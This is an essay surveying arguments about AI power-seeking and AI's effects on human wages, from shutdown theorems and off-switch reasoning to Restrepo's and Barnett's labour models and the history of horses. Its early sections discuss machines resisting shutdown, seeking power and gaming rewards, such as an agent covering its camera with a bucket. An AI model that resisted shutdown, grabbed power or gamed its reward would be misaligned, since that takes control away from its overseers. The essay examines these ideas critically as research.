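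In many other choices, neither set of options contains the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. In a case with ten possible outcomes, one position might let an agent rule out a single outcome and get one of the other nine at random. Another might let it raise the chance of a single outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes all the others should prefer the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome should prefer the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome rather than 11%. Neither position is more powerful overall, so the claim that agents seek power doesn't predict which one an agent would choose.

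The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent could gain near-absolute power, since that much power would let it achieve almost any goal it happened to have. Tarsney thinks the claim is of relatively little use for predicting what happens in a world like the present one, where there are many rivals and grabbing power is risky and uses up resources.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To show that machines would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would care so little about the consequences that they would do so to gain power.

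Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which some take as proof that machines will resist being switched off. In its simplest illustration, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. The rooms offer several possible futures, while shutdown offers one. Whatever values the agent assigns to these states, at least as many rearrangements of those values favour the larger room as favour shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours going there. So either designers could make a dangerous machine harmless by giving it the option of entering Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what a real agent will want.

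A weaker version of Russell's point holds. A machine with a goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, unless it values something else strongly enough to hold it back. Thorstad is hopeful that machines will have other values. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do on a long task with access to money and tools.

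### Gorillas did not design humans

The biggest difference between the two cases is that gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. Carlsmith likewise notes that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. They can choose what to train a system on, test it before release and decide what it is allowed to access.

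Russell would use this control to make machines unsure of what people want. Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that its plan would help its owner and a 40% chance that it would do equal harm. If help counts as +10 and harm as −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the machine instead leaves the off switch working, and the owner uses it only when the plan is harmful, the average rises to 6, so the machine does better by its own standards if it lets the owner stop it. The result depends on the machine being unsure and on the owner judging well, and Russell concedes that people often act against their own preferences.

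But designers do not always get what they intended. Thorstad recounts how one artificial agent, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. He regards such failures as typical of simple systems and expects them to become rarer. Carlsmith leaves open whether human control over the design process will be good enough. Most people will have no part in that process and must rely on a few companies and whoever regulates them. Their position is better than the gorillas' only if those companies and regulators are accountable to them.

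Designing the machines therefore puts humans in a different position from gorillas, but it doesn't determine whether humans would keep control. The gorillas' fate shows that a species can lose control of its future to a cleverer one, but not how likely this is when the species builds the cleverer one itself.

### From an intelligence gap to a power gap

To have power over anyone, a system needs access to money, machinery, computer accounts, or people who act on its advice. Owners usually grant access willingly, because a system that can do nothing is of little use. A very capable system might also get access by hacking or persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, gaining access by persuasion would be much harder.

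The system's goals matter more if it seizes power, whether suddenly or bit by bit, than if people simply hand their decisions over. Russell worries about a future in which machines manage civilisation and people grow enfeebled, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Neither that story nor gradual disempowerment requires a hostile machine.

Dependence makes either kind of loss hard to reverse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that by the time a superintelligence became threatening, it might be so deeply embedded in power grids, financial networks and communications that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

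Dependence can also protect people when machines depend on them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish superintelligence that can either trade with people or steal from them. If people can move to a rival system, stealing too much drives them away and leaves less to take. Even if they cannot leave, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so the machine takes some of their output but not all of it. Butler similarly predicted that machines would treat people kindly because they needed human help. This protection lasts only while people produce something the machine cannot get more cheaply without them.

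The last condition is weak oversight. People who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still judge the results, but only if they learn what they are. In 2026, evaluators found that advanced AI systems were becoming harder to oversee.

Greater intelligence makes each of these conditions more likely, though it is not one of them. Owners give a more intelligent system more access because it can do more with it. They also depend on it sooner and find its work harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to counteract this, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Market pressure should work well against mistakes that customers notice, but it gives a firm much less reason to keep staff who could overrule or replace a system that is nearly always right.

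## Comparative advantage, horses and the wage a person could earn

A firm that no longer needs people to direct its machines might still hire people if their work is cheap enough. Economists' standard reason to expect this, even if machines become better than people at everything, is *comparative advantage*. The party with a comparative advantage in producing something is the one that gives up the least other output to produce it. Even a person who is worse than the machines at every task has a comparative advantage in something. This is a good reason to think people could find work, but there is much less reason to think they could live on the pay.

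### The cook and the machine

Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 100 analyses of company accounts or 10 meals, while a person can produce either one analysis or one meal. The machine is better at both, but cooking a meal takes it six minutes, in which it could have produced 10 analyses. A person who cooks a meal gives up only one analysis. So the person has a comparative advantage in cooking, and the machine has one in analysis.

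Suppose ten people and one machine work for an hour. If the machine cooks and the people analyse, they produce 10 meals and 10 analyses. If they swap, they produce 10 meals and 100 analyses. Both sides gain from trading at any rate between one and ten analyses per meal. At a rate of five, a cook gets five analyses for an hour's work instead of the one she could have produced herself, and the machine's owner gives up five analyses for a meal instead of the ten lost by having the machine cook it.

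This works out well for the cook because there is only one machine, and its time is valuable. But anyone with enough compute can copy software. Suppose machine time costs $100 an hour. Nobody will pay the cook more than $10 an hour, because a machine can do an hour of her cooking in a tenth of an hour. If owners keep adding machines until an hour of machine time costs $1, the most she can earn is 10 cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and both sides still gain from the trade. The 2026 essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage is compatible with a collapse in wages.

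Cheaper machines lower the cook's wage, but they also make other things cheaper. When machine time costs $100 an hour, an analysis costs $1 and she earns $10 an hour. When machine time costs $1 an hour, an analysis costs one cent and she earns ten cents an hour. An hour's pay buys her 10 analyses in both cases. It would also buy her a meal if machine time were the meal's only cost, but meals need ingredients, and ten cents may not cover them.

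Ingredients need land and energy, which may not get cheaper. Suppose they always cost $2 a meal. When machine time is expensive, a meal costs $12 and the cook must work 72 minutes to buy one. When it is cheap, a meal costs $2.10, but she must work 21 hours. So whether she could survive on her wage depends mostly on the prices of food, housing and fuel, and hardly at all on the price of analyses.

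The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful about the wage itself. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished with clarifications in 2026, he imagines some compute that could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth only $200. If the same compute could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would lose $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient. Patients in a society that AI had made enormously rich might pay her very well. Smith argues that no amount of compute would change this, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it.

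That seems too strong. If compute earns $2,000 doing engineering work and costs far less to supply, investors will keep adding more until the last unit earns roughly what it costs. The doctor's wage therefore depends on how expensive it is to add compute. Smith thinks it will stay expensive and cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

Smith also accepts that comparative advantage would stop protecting people if energy became the main limit on AI, because people need energy too. The owners of AI could then bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food. He gives two precedents for markets sending a scarce resource to distant, richer buyers. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households in the area short, and growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late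 1800s. By 2026 he was presenting his post as an argument for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

### Barnett's argument

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that AGI could push human wages below the *subsistence wage*, the lowest wage a person can live on. He assumes that AGI can substitute for people in all work, including physical work and any new jobs that appear later. Adding AGI systems to the economy is then like adding workers. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one extra worker would add to output, and this amount shrinks as the number of workers grows, if everything else stays the same.

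Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour (people and AGI together), $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $W$ is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. The wage is the extra output from a little more labour:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}W^{c}$$

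Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI makes the labour force ten times larger and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 40% of its old level. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage still falls, to about 79%, because the supply of land is fixed. With a thousand times as much labour and capital, the wage halves. Better technology could make up for this if it doubled output from the same inputs.

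Barnett thinks capital may be the bottleneck in the short run. Doubling the American railway network would take extensive planning and many permits, while the world's compute doubles every few years. AGI might therefore fill the labour market long before there was enough equipment for everyone to work with. But AGI could also speed up construction and invention, and Barnett finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years after it arrives.

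Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy would still be scarce, and adding more AGI systems would lower wages. He compares this with the world before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth repeatedly pushed wages down to subsistence.

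In that world, if wages stayed below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI would remove this floor on wages, because machines would keep up the supply of labour however many people stopped working. Wages could then fall towards the cost of the energy an AGI system needs to do the same job, which Barnett expects to be less than the cost of feeding a person. He adds that comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, for much the same reason that it couldn't keep the cook's pay above 10 cents.

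Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and about a two in three chance before 2125. These odds, which he did not calculate from the formula, allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which people do not fully trust AGI to manage things. They concern only wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people would live, since they could have income from investments, government support or charity.

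The argument from physical limits is fairly convincing that wages will eventually fall, as long as the number of machines keeps growing. But it has little bearing on whether they will fall by 2045, since nobody expects technology to be near its limits by then. That depends on whether AGI grows faster than everything that makes labour productive, and Barnett himself thinks wages could go either way in the short run.

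### What it takes for wages to fall

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) cites the past three centuries as grounds for optimism. Population growth, cities, transport and telecommunications brought people of below-average ability into competition with tens or hundreds of millions of people better than them at any job. The incomes of these less able people still rose a great deal, because they specialised and traded with their more able competitors.

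But those competitors were human, so they took about twenty years to raise and needed food and housing like anyone else. Readers of Tabarrok's post similarly objected that AGI could make human work nearly worthless without being free, as long as it was easy to scale and cheaper than keeping a person alive. In a follow-up, Tabarrok conceded that higher wages were not guaranteed but still thought people would do well, because AI is not a perfect substitute for them. A machine is a perfect substitute for people if it replaces the same number of them in every task. The machine in the cooking example is an imperfect substitute because it replaces 100 analysts but only 10 cooks.

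*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell, examines what happens to wages if machines can produce everything by themselves, and more cheaply than people do now. If doubling the number of people and machines also doubles output (constant returns to scale), the effect of adding machines depends on how well they substitute for people. Adding perfect substitutes leaves wages unchanged, because the new machines produce more goods without making anyone's work less productive. If the machines are imperfect substitutes, adding more of them raises wages. In one of Trammell's formulas, a hundredfold increase in machines can raise the wage from 11 to 101 units of output, even though workers' share of output falls from about 9% to 1%.

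Wages reliably fall if machines are perfect or nearly perfect substitutes for people and if natural resources are so scarce that doubling both people and machines less than doubles output. Trammell thinks people overlook the second condition when they argue that nobody would hire them at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a little electricity. If the electricity can produce so much of value, its price will be high, and the robot won't be cheap to run.

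Barnett commented that these were almost exactly the conditions in his own article. A reader was puzzled, because Barnett had seemed to think wages below subsistence fairly likely, while Trammell's account seemed to require "a weird combination of conditions" for wages to fall at all. Barnett replied that he found the conditions for wages below subsistence fairly plausible. Trammell had not estimated how likely they were. He thought natural resource scarcity was a weak force at present, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources, but he limited this judgment to economies not too different from today's. Barnett is thinking of a time when computers compete with farms for land throughout the solar system.

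Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. Investors can buy equipment for people to use, or they can buy machines that work alone. If stand-alone machines become much more productive, investors move money into them, and people are left with fewer and poorer tools. In a simple version of his model, in which equipment and labour matter equally to what people produce, the wage halves each time stand-alone machines double in productivity. Better tools for people, such as kitchen equipment for a cook, would offset this, but only if they improved fast enough.

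Trammell and Korinek, surveying research on full automation, also leave open whether wages would rise or fall. Output would explode but labour's share of it would plummet, so the result depends on which effect is larger. This makes it hard to defend a confident prediction of either starvation wages or high ones.

### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines made redundant. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses had in farming. He had already used the comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to question the usual measure of productivity, total output divided by the number of workers. If the harvest stays constant while tractors replace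 horses, the harvest per horse goes up every year, so the horses appear more productive as farms use fewer of them.

The number of horses and mules in the United States increased sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. In England, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But trains also brought far more goods and passengers into towns, and horses carried them from the station. On farms, steam engines powered threshing machines and pulled a few ploughs, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, while animals supplied most of the power for everything else.

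The petrol engine eventually took over all of this work. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) lists 24.0 million horses and mules in 1910, 26.5 million in 1915, 18.9 million in 1930, 7.6 million in 1950 and 3.1 million in 1960. The population fell by about 87% between 1910 and 1960.

Horses disappeared from the cities first, as cars and lorries took over haulage and passenger transport. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the main history of the change on farms, reports that the number of non-farm horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Tractors took longer to replace horses on farms because at first they could do only some of a horse's jobs. The huge early models could plough, harrow and drive other machines by a belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do this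 and also power the equipment it towed. Rubber tyres, which spread rapidly in the 1930s, made tractors better at hauling and let farmers use them on widely separated fields. More than 70% of farms still had horses or mules in 1940, and many of these also had a tractor. Tractors supplied about 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

Farmers kept using horses for as long as they did partly because horses became cheaper. A horse earns no wage, but its price reflects what its work is worth to a buyer. Olmstead and Rhode found that the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed also became cheaper, because tractors increased the supply of farm products. So for a while, a team of horses could cost a farmer about as much to use as a tractor.

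Breeders foresaw the fall in demand for horses. They compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a foal, and by the mid-1920s the number of registered breeding males in several important states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Millions of horses were still at work, but few farmers were investing in new ones. Employment figures for people could mislead in a similar way, because an occupation can look healthy after employers have stopped training anyone for it. Smith points out that this would be hard to undo. If AI did doctors' work for ten years and was then needed for more valuable work, most medical schools might already have closed.

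Horses lost their work despite comparative advantage because they cost money to keep. Once a horse's work was worth less than its upkeep, its owner did better without it, whatever its comparative advantage. A horse needs feed, a stable and somebody to look after it. Smith thinks urban land and human time were the most important costs, since feed was getting cheaper. On farms, tractors were saving an estimated 760 million hours a year of animal care by 1944, according to Olmstead and Rhode.

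In one respect, horses were better off than people would be in Barnett's scenario, because tractors did not compete with them for feed. The cropland that Americans used to feed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, so there was plenty of land to feed the horses that remained. Data centres, by contrast, use land and electricity that people also want.

### How people differ from horses

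Leontief's prediction has not come true for people. In 1982 he worried that American unemployment was ratcheting upwards from one recession to the next, and it was above 10% from September of that year until the following June. But Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that it was at 5.5% or below in several later periods. Technology has instead disrupted the work of particular people and made wages more unequal. This record counts against Leontief's timing, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because horses also had a long and excellent record of employment until a machine could do all their work.

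People can learn new jobs, which is the main reason earlier machines did not leave them idle. Smith gives the example of digital media marketing, a field in which nobody worked in 1950. After inflation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974. Horses could move from pulling stagecoaches to pulling station carts, but they could not learn jobs such as driving a tractor. This difference matters a great deal as long as machines learn new work more slowly than people do. But it gives no lasting protection against AGI as Barnett defines it, because such a system could do the new jobs as well.

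People, unlike horses, can also own things, so a person whose work has become worthless might still receive rent or dividends. That would protect her income but not her wage, and only if she already owned something. Owners' spending might also support other people's wages. Tabarrok expects people to own the AI systems and to spend much of the proceeds on things that humans can produce.

Unlike horses, people can also vote to tax the owners of AI, limit the land and energy that data centres use, or reserve some jobs for humans. Smith thinks most governments would step in if human lives were at stake. But that depends on who the government answers to. The victims of the Indian famine in his own example lived under British rule and could not vote the government out.

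Firms could still find buyers if wages collapsed, even though workers are also customers. They could sell to the owners of other firms, or to firms that are building more machines. People without an income would still need food, but their need would not create demand in a market.

Customers' preferences do matter when they want a human being in particular. The United States had 9.2 million horses in 2003, according to an industry estimate reported by Kilby, and most were kept for recreation, because people who want to ride a horse can't use a tractor instead. Similarly, a chess program can beat any grandmaster and costs almost nothing to run, but people still pay to watch grandmasters play each other. Cheap machine time does not directly cap pay for such work, because no amount of it produces a human performance. Pay would depend on how much of their income customers chose to spend on it,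 and on how many people who had lost other jobs were trying to make a living from the same work.

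## How human work could become a tiny share of a growing economy

Wages could stay well above subsistence while human work became almost irrelevant to production. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo models how this could happen in the long run if AGI existed and computing resources kept growing. In his model, people on average earn more than they did before AGI, but the *labour share*, the part of national income that pays for work, falls towards zero. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". That is nearly the test for economic inferiority, except that it covers only people's work and not their savings.

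### From two premises to a cap on wages

Restrepo assumes that AGI makes it possible to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, though this may not always be worth the cost. He also assumes that compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as well as the computing.

People and compute can then do the same work side by side. Suppose it takes 50 units of compute to do what a farm worker does in an hour. Three hours of human work and 100 units of compute then do as much farming as five hours of human work.

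Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if output cannot keep growing unless that work expands too or becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping a country secure. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising too much. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, judicial work and possibly academic economics.

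Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people farmed and machines did everything else, the machines' output would grow every year but the harvest would not, so food would become more and more expensive until using compute for farming became profitable. People might still farm, but alongside machines. Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which does not require each side to have its own speciality. The classic example with two countries and two goods implies only that at least one country specialises. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

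Once compute does some of every kind of bottleneck work, it also sets the value of a worker. An hour on the farm frees 50 units of compute for use elsewhere, so it is worth exactly as much as 50 more units. Before AGI, compute and people multiply each other's output, because extra computers achieve little without people to do the rest of the work. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

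$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the total compute and $A$ is the output from one unit of it. $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the compute needed to replicate one of them in the most compute-intensive task they can do. Each person's wage is $A c_s$, the value of the compute they save.

Suppose a unit of compute produces 40 cents of output an hour, so the farm worker earns $20 an hour. A hundred such workers produce as much as 5,000 units of compute. If the economy also has 5,000 units of compute, it produces $4,000 an hour and the workers earn half of it. If compute grows to 495,000 units, output rises to $200,000 an hour. The workers still earn $20 an hour each, but their combined pay is now 1% of output.

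The same ceiling applies to the wages of people who do supplementary work. People may still do all the work in some of these trades, perhaps pottery, but in Restrepo's model this happens because they earn less than the ceiling, so replacing them would waste compute.

### How small the share could get

The labour share cannot exceed human work's part of all computing resources, with people counted in units of the compute needed to replicate them:

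$$\text{labour share} \le \frac{\sum_s c_s H_s}{Q + \sum_s c_s H_s}$$

To get a sense of scale, Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second. At the higher figure, eight billion people are equivalent to $8 \times 10^{27}$ operations a second. If the world's computers could perform $10^{30}$, the bound would be

$$\frac{8\times 10^{27}}{10^{30} + 8\times 10^{27}} \approx 0.8\%$$

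If half of all people then stopped working, output would fall by at most about 0.4%. Using the lower estimate for the brain, it would fall by at most 0.008%.

Restrepo puts present capacity at about $10^{21}$, citing a 2023 estimate. At that level the bound is almost 100%, so it rules out nothing. Reaching $10^{30}$ would take a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. He also cites an estimate that capacity could reach $10^{54}$ in the long run.

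The brain figures are only a stand-in for the compute needed to replicate someone's work, and the two may differ. A pocket calculator multiplies with far less computation than a human brain uses, while a robot may need a great deal of computation to cross a cluttered room. If the figures are wrong, the human share would become tiny at a different date, but it would still become tiny, because in the model compute eventually outgrows any fixed amount of human work.

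### Why wages need not collapse

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no automation at all. If they were lower, a small group of workers could raise total output by moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way, because they would make more there than they had been adding to output outside. But a competitive economy already produces as much as possible, so no move could raise its output. This holds for workers as a group, and some of them could still earn much less than before.

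In Restrepo's equations, wages can keep growing if AI also does scientific research. If compute grows by 30% a year and technology grows a third as fast, because new ideas get harder to find, wages rise by about 10% a year and output by about 40%. People get richer, but labour's share of output shrinks by more than a fifth each year.

Barnett's prediction of wages below subsistence involves similar machines but depends, in the long run, on land being scarce. In Restrepo's main model, only human skill is in fixed supply, and in the long run a unit of compute produces as much in a huge economy as in a small one. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if output depends on other finite resources, because people in the zone without AGI would have to compete with everyone else for them. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds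 that wages and land rents taken together would still rise, but workers who rent their land or homes could still be worse off if rents rose more than their wages.

### The comparison with today's wages

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers already live in a partly automated economy. Wages could be higher than in a world without machines and still be lower than they are now.

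*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines can do increasingly complex tasks, and people do the rest. Because every task is necessary, wages are high as long as machines are plentiful and workers for the remaining tasks are scarce.

Labour stays scarce in this model only while capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and about 61% of tasks automated, a ratio of roughly 1.6. If machines could suddenly do 90% of tasks, the ratio would be 9. There would be too many workers for the remaining tasks, so some would have to compete with machines at the automated ones, and everyone's wage would fall to the return on a machine. With the capital stock unchanged, this happens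 once machines can do about 82% of tasks. Investment in more machines delays it by making workers scarcer relative to capital. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

They simulate four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
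| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units, which the collapse cuts by nearly two-thirds, to 0.5. Workers in this model would also earn 0.5 if no task had ever been automated, so Restrepo's guarantee holds even though they are far worse off than when the simulation began. Restrepo himself describes such losses when compute is plentiful. Machines then take over a task as soon as the software works, and workers' wages drop at once when they lose the last task that only their group could do. If compute is scarce, machines take over more slowly and total wages rise throughout.

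Korinek and Suh also test what happens when 10% of income goes to the owners of something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. This supports Barnett's concern about natural resources. But if automation also speeds up innovation, the returns to everything, including labour, rise.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would necessarily be paid the value of what they add to output. If the owners of AI firms became wealthy enough to dominate politics, they might change how income is distributed. This objection applies to nearly all the models discussed here, because they assume competitive markets. It also means the labour share matters even if wages are good, because it affects who has the money to influence the rules.

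Thompson and colleagues also question how fast compute can grow. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. A computer vision study they cite estimates that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades at some tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But better algorithms can make up for slower improvement in chips. By another estimate they cite, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. These points mostly concern how soon Restrepo's economy could arrive, although Thompson and colleagues also think compute might stop growing before then.

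### Falling share, rising wages

The average wage is output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If the share fell from 60% to 45% while output per hour doubled, the wage would rise by half. Those two percentages come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even in that scenario, labour's share remains far above zero. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than 0.5 percentage points to growth and 0.1 points to unemployment.

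Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share has usually raised wages. They prove that, for a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share. Until the share falls to that level, automation raises output per hour by more than enough to offset workers' smaller share, but further automation after that lowers wages.

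Autor and Kausik then use data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries to estimate whether each country's labour share is above or below the level that would maximise wages. In all twelve, it appears to be above. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly after 1995, and Autor and Kausik estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6%.

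These results show that a shrinking share need not mean shrinking pay, but they are weak evidence about AGI. They come from decades in which machines replaced people at some tasks and made them more productive at others. The theorem itself implies that if capital per worker stays the same, automation must eventually lower wages, since workers with no share of output earn nothing. Restrepo's model avoids this result because compute keeps growing, so an ever-smaller share of output can still be a decent wage. Autor and Kausik also assume that new technology or investment causes the fall in labor's share. If firms are instead using market power to keep more of the income, a falling share lowers wages directly.

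Optimistic and pessimistic models differ mainly in how easily AI can replace workers. In Yango (2026), *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, better AI raises wages unless it can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates describe past technology, whereas Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to replace people at everything.

### Teams of people against teams of machines

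The models so far mostly compare a worker with the compute that could do the same work, but firms usually hire people to work together. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute in October 2026, Imas, Koh and Legg argue that economic change depends on how well AI systems coordinate as well as on how skilled each one is. They draw on a model from their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

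Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Because a product needs both skills, a coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a balanced team of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Coordinators score 1 at both skills, so they are the least competent alone, but they help others work together.

In this model, competence raises what each member of a firm produces, and coordination determines how large the firm can usefully become. Dividing up the work makes people more productive at first, but meetings and misunderstandings eventually use up the gains. With the coders' coordination score of 0.75, the best size is six people. With AI agents at 0.78, it is about seven. If the score passes 1, adding members always raises output per member, so there is no best size.

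If firms add AI that only matches the average person working alone, human teams are still better, and all fourteen people keep their jobs. But according to a Chinese news report on the paper, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), the specialists' pay falls by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' pay falls by 46%. Firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like for the price of compute, which ends the scarcity that had kept human pay high. So a version of Restrepo's cap can hold wages down well before AI is better than people at everything.

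If the AI then surpasses every specialist but still coordinates poorly, the specialists' pay drops to 0.39. The coordinators now earn more, at 0.48, because highly skilled machines that work badly together need someone to organise them. This advantage disappears once AI can coordinate too. In another case, 新智元 reports, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when AI's coordination score passes 0.8521, because firms made up entirely of AI can then undercut every human firm.

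Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and the exact threshold has no meaning outside a fourteen-person example with an invented formula. The general points have better evidence. According to 新智元, the researchers tested 100 people in six subjects and found that a person's score in one subject was a poor predictor of their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so adding copies does not add complementary strengths. The working paper also cites tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information or failed to check their work.

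Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment. That follows in a model where pay adjusts immediately, but real employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff. They may find it easier to hire fewer newcomers or offer them less. If so, the effects would appear first among young workers.

### Paying for a person

Restrepo argues that machines could take over even work where the "human touch" may seem impossible to replace, such as therapy and healthcare, because enough compute can make up for what a machine lacks. In his model, customers' preference for a human just means that more compute is needed to replace the person. He imagines an AI therapist that has the skills of the best in the world and perfect information about its client, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human instead. He also asks whether parents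 would refuse a far better diagnosis for their sick child because the system that made it lacked the human touch.

This works well for medicine, because a patient mainly wants to get better, but it works badly when the customer specifically wants a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose spectators come to see human struggle and achievement. Restrepo's cap would not apply to athletes' wages, just as cheap chess programs don't cap what grandmasters earn.

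Experiments have found that people value human work beyond its visible results. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-made paintings and randomly labelled some as human-made. Participants liked those more and judged them more beautiful, more profound and worth more. In *Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) found that people cared more about human labour when buying something to express who they are than when buying it for its function.

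The paintings also illustrate a practical problem, because participants were responding to a false label. If machine-made goods are indistinguishable from human-made ones, people can earn a premium only where buyers can verify who did the work, which is easy at a concert but hard with a novel.

A premium for human work is also not enough to keep labour's share from vanishing. That depends on how spending changes as people get richer. If people always spent 5% of their income on live performances, care and other work that only humans could provide, the labour share could never fall below 5%. If the economy grew a hundredfold, the people doing this work would together earn a hundred times as much. But if people spent roughly the same amount on human work however rich they became, the share would still shrink towards zero. The experiments do not settle this, because they compare products at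 a single level of income. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, though AI may come to provide much of each.

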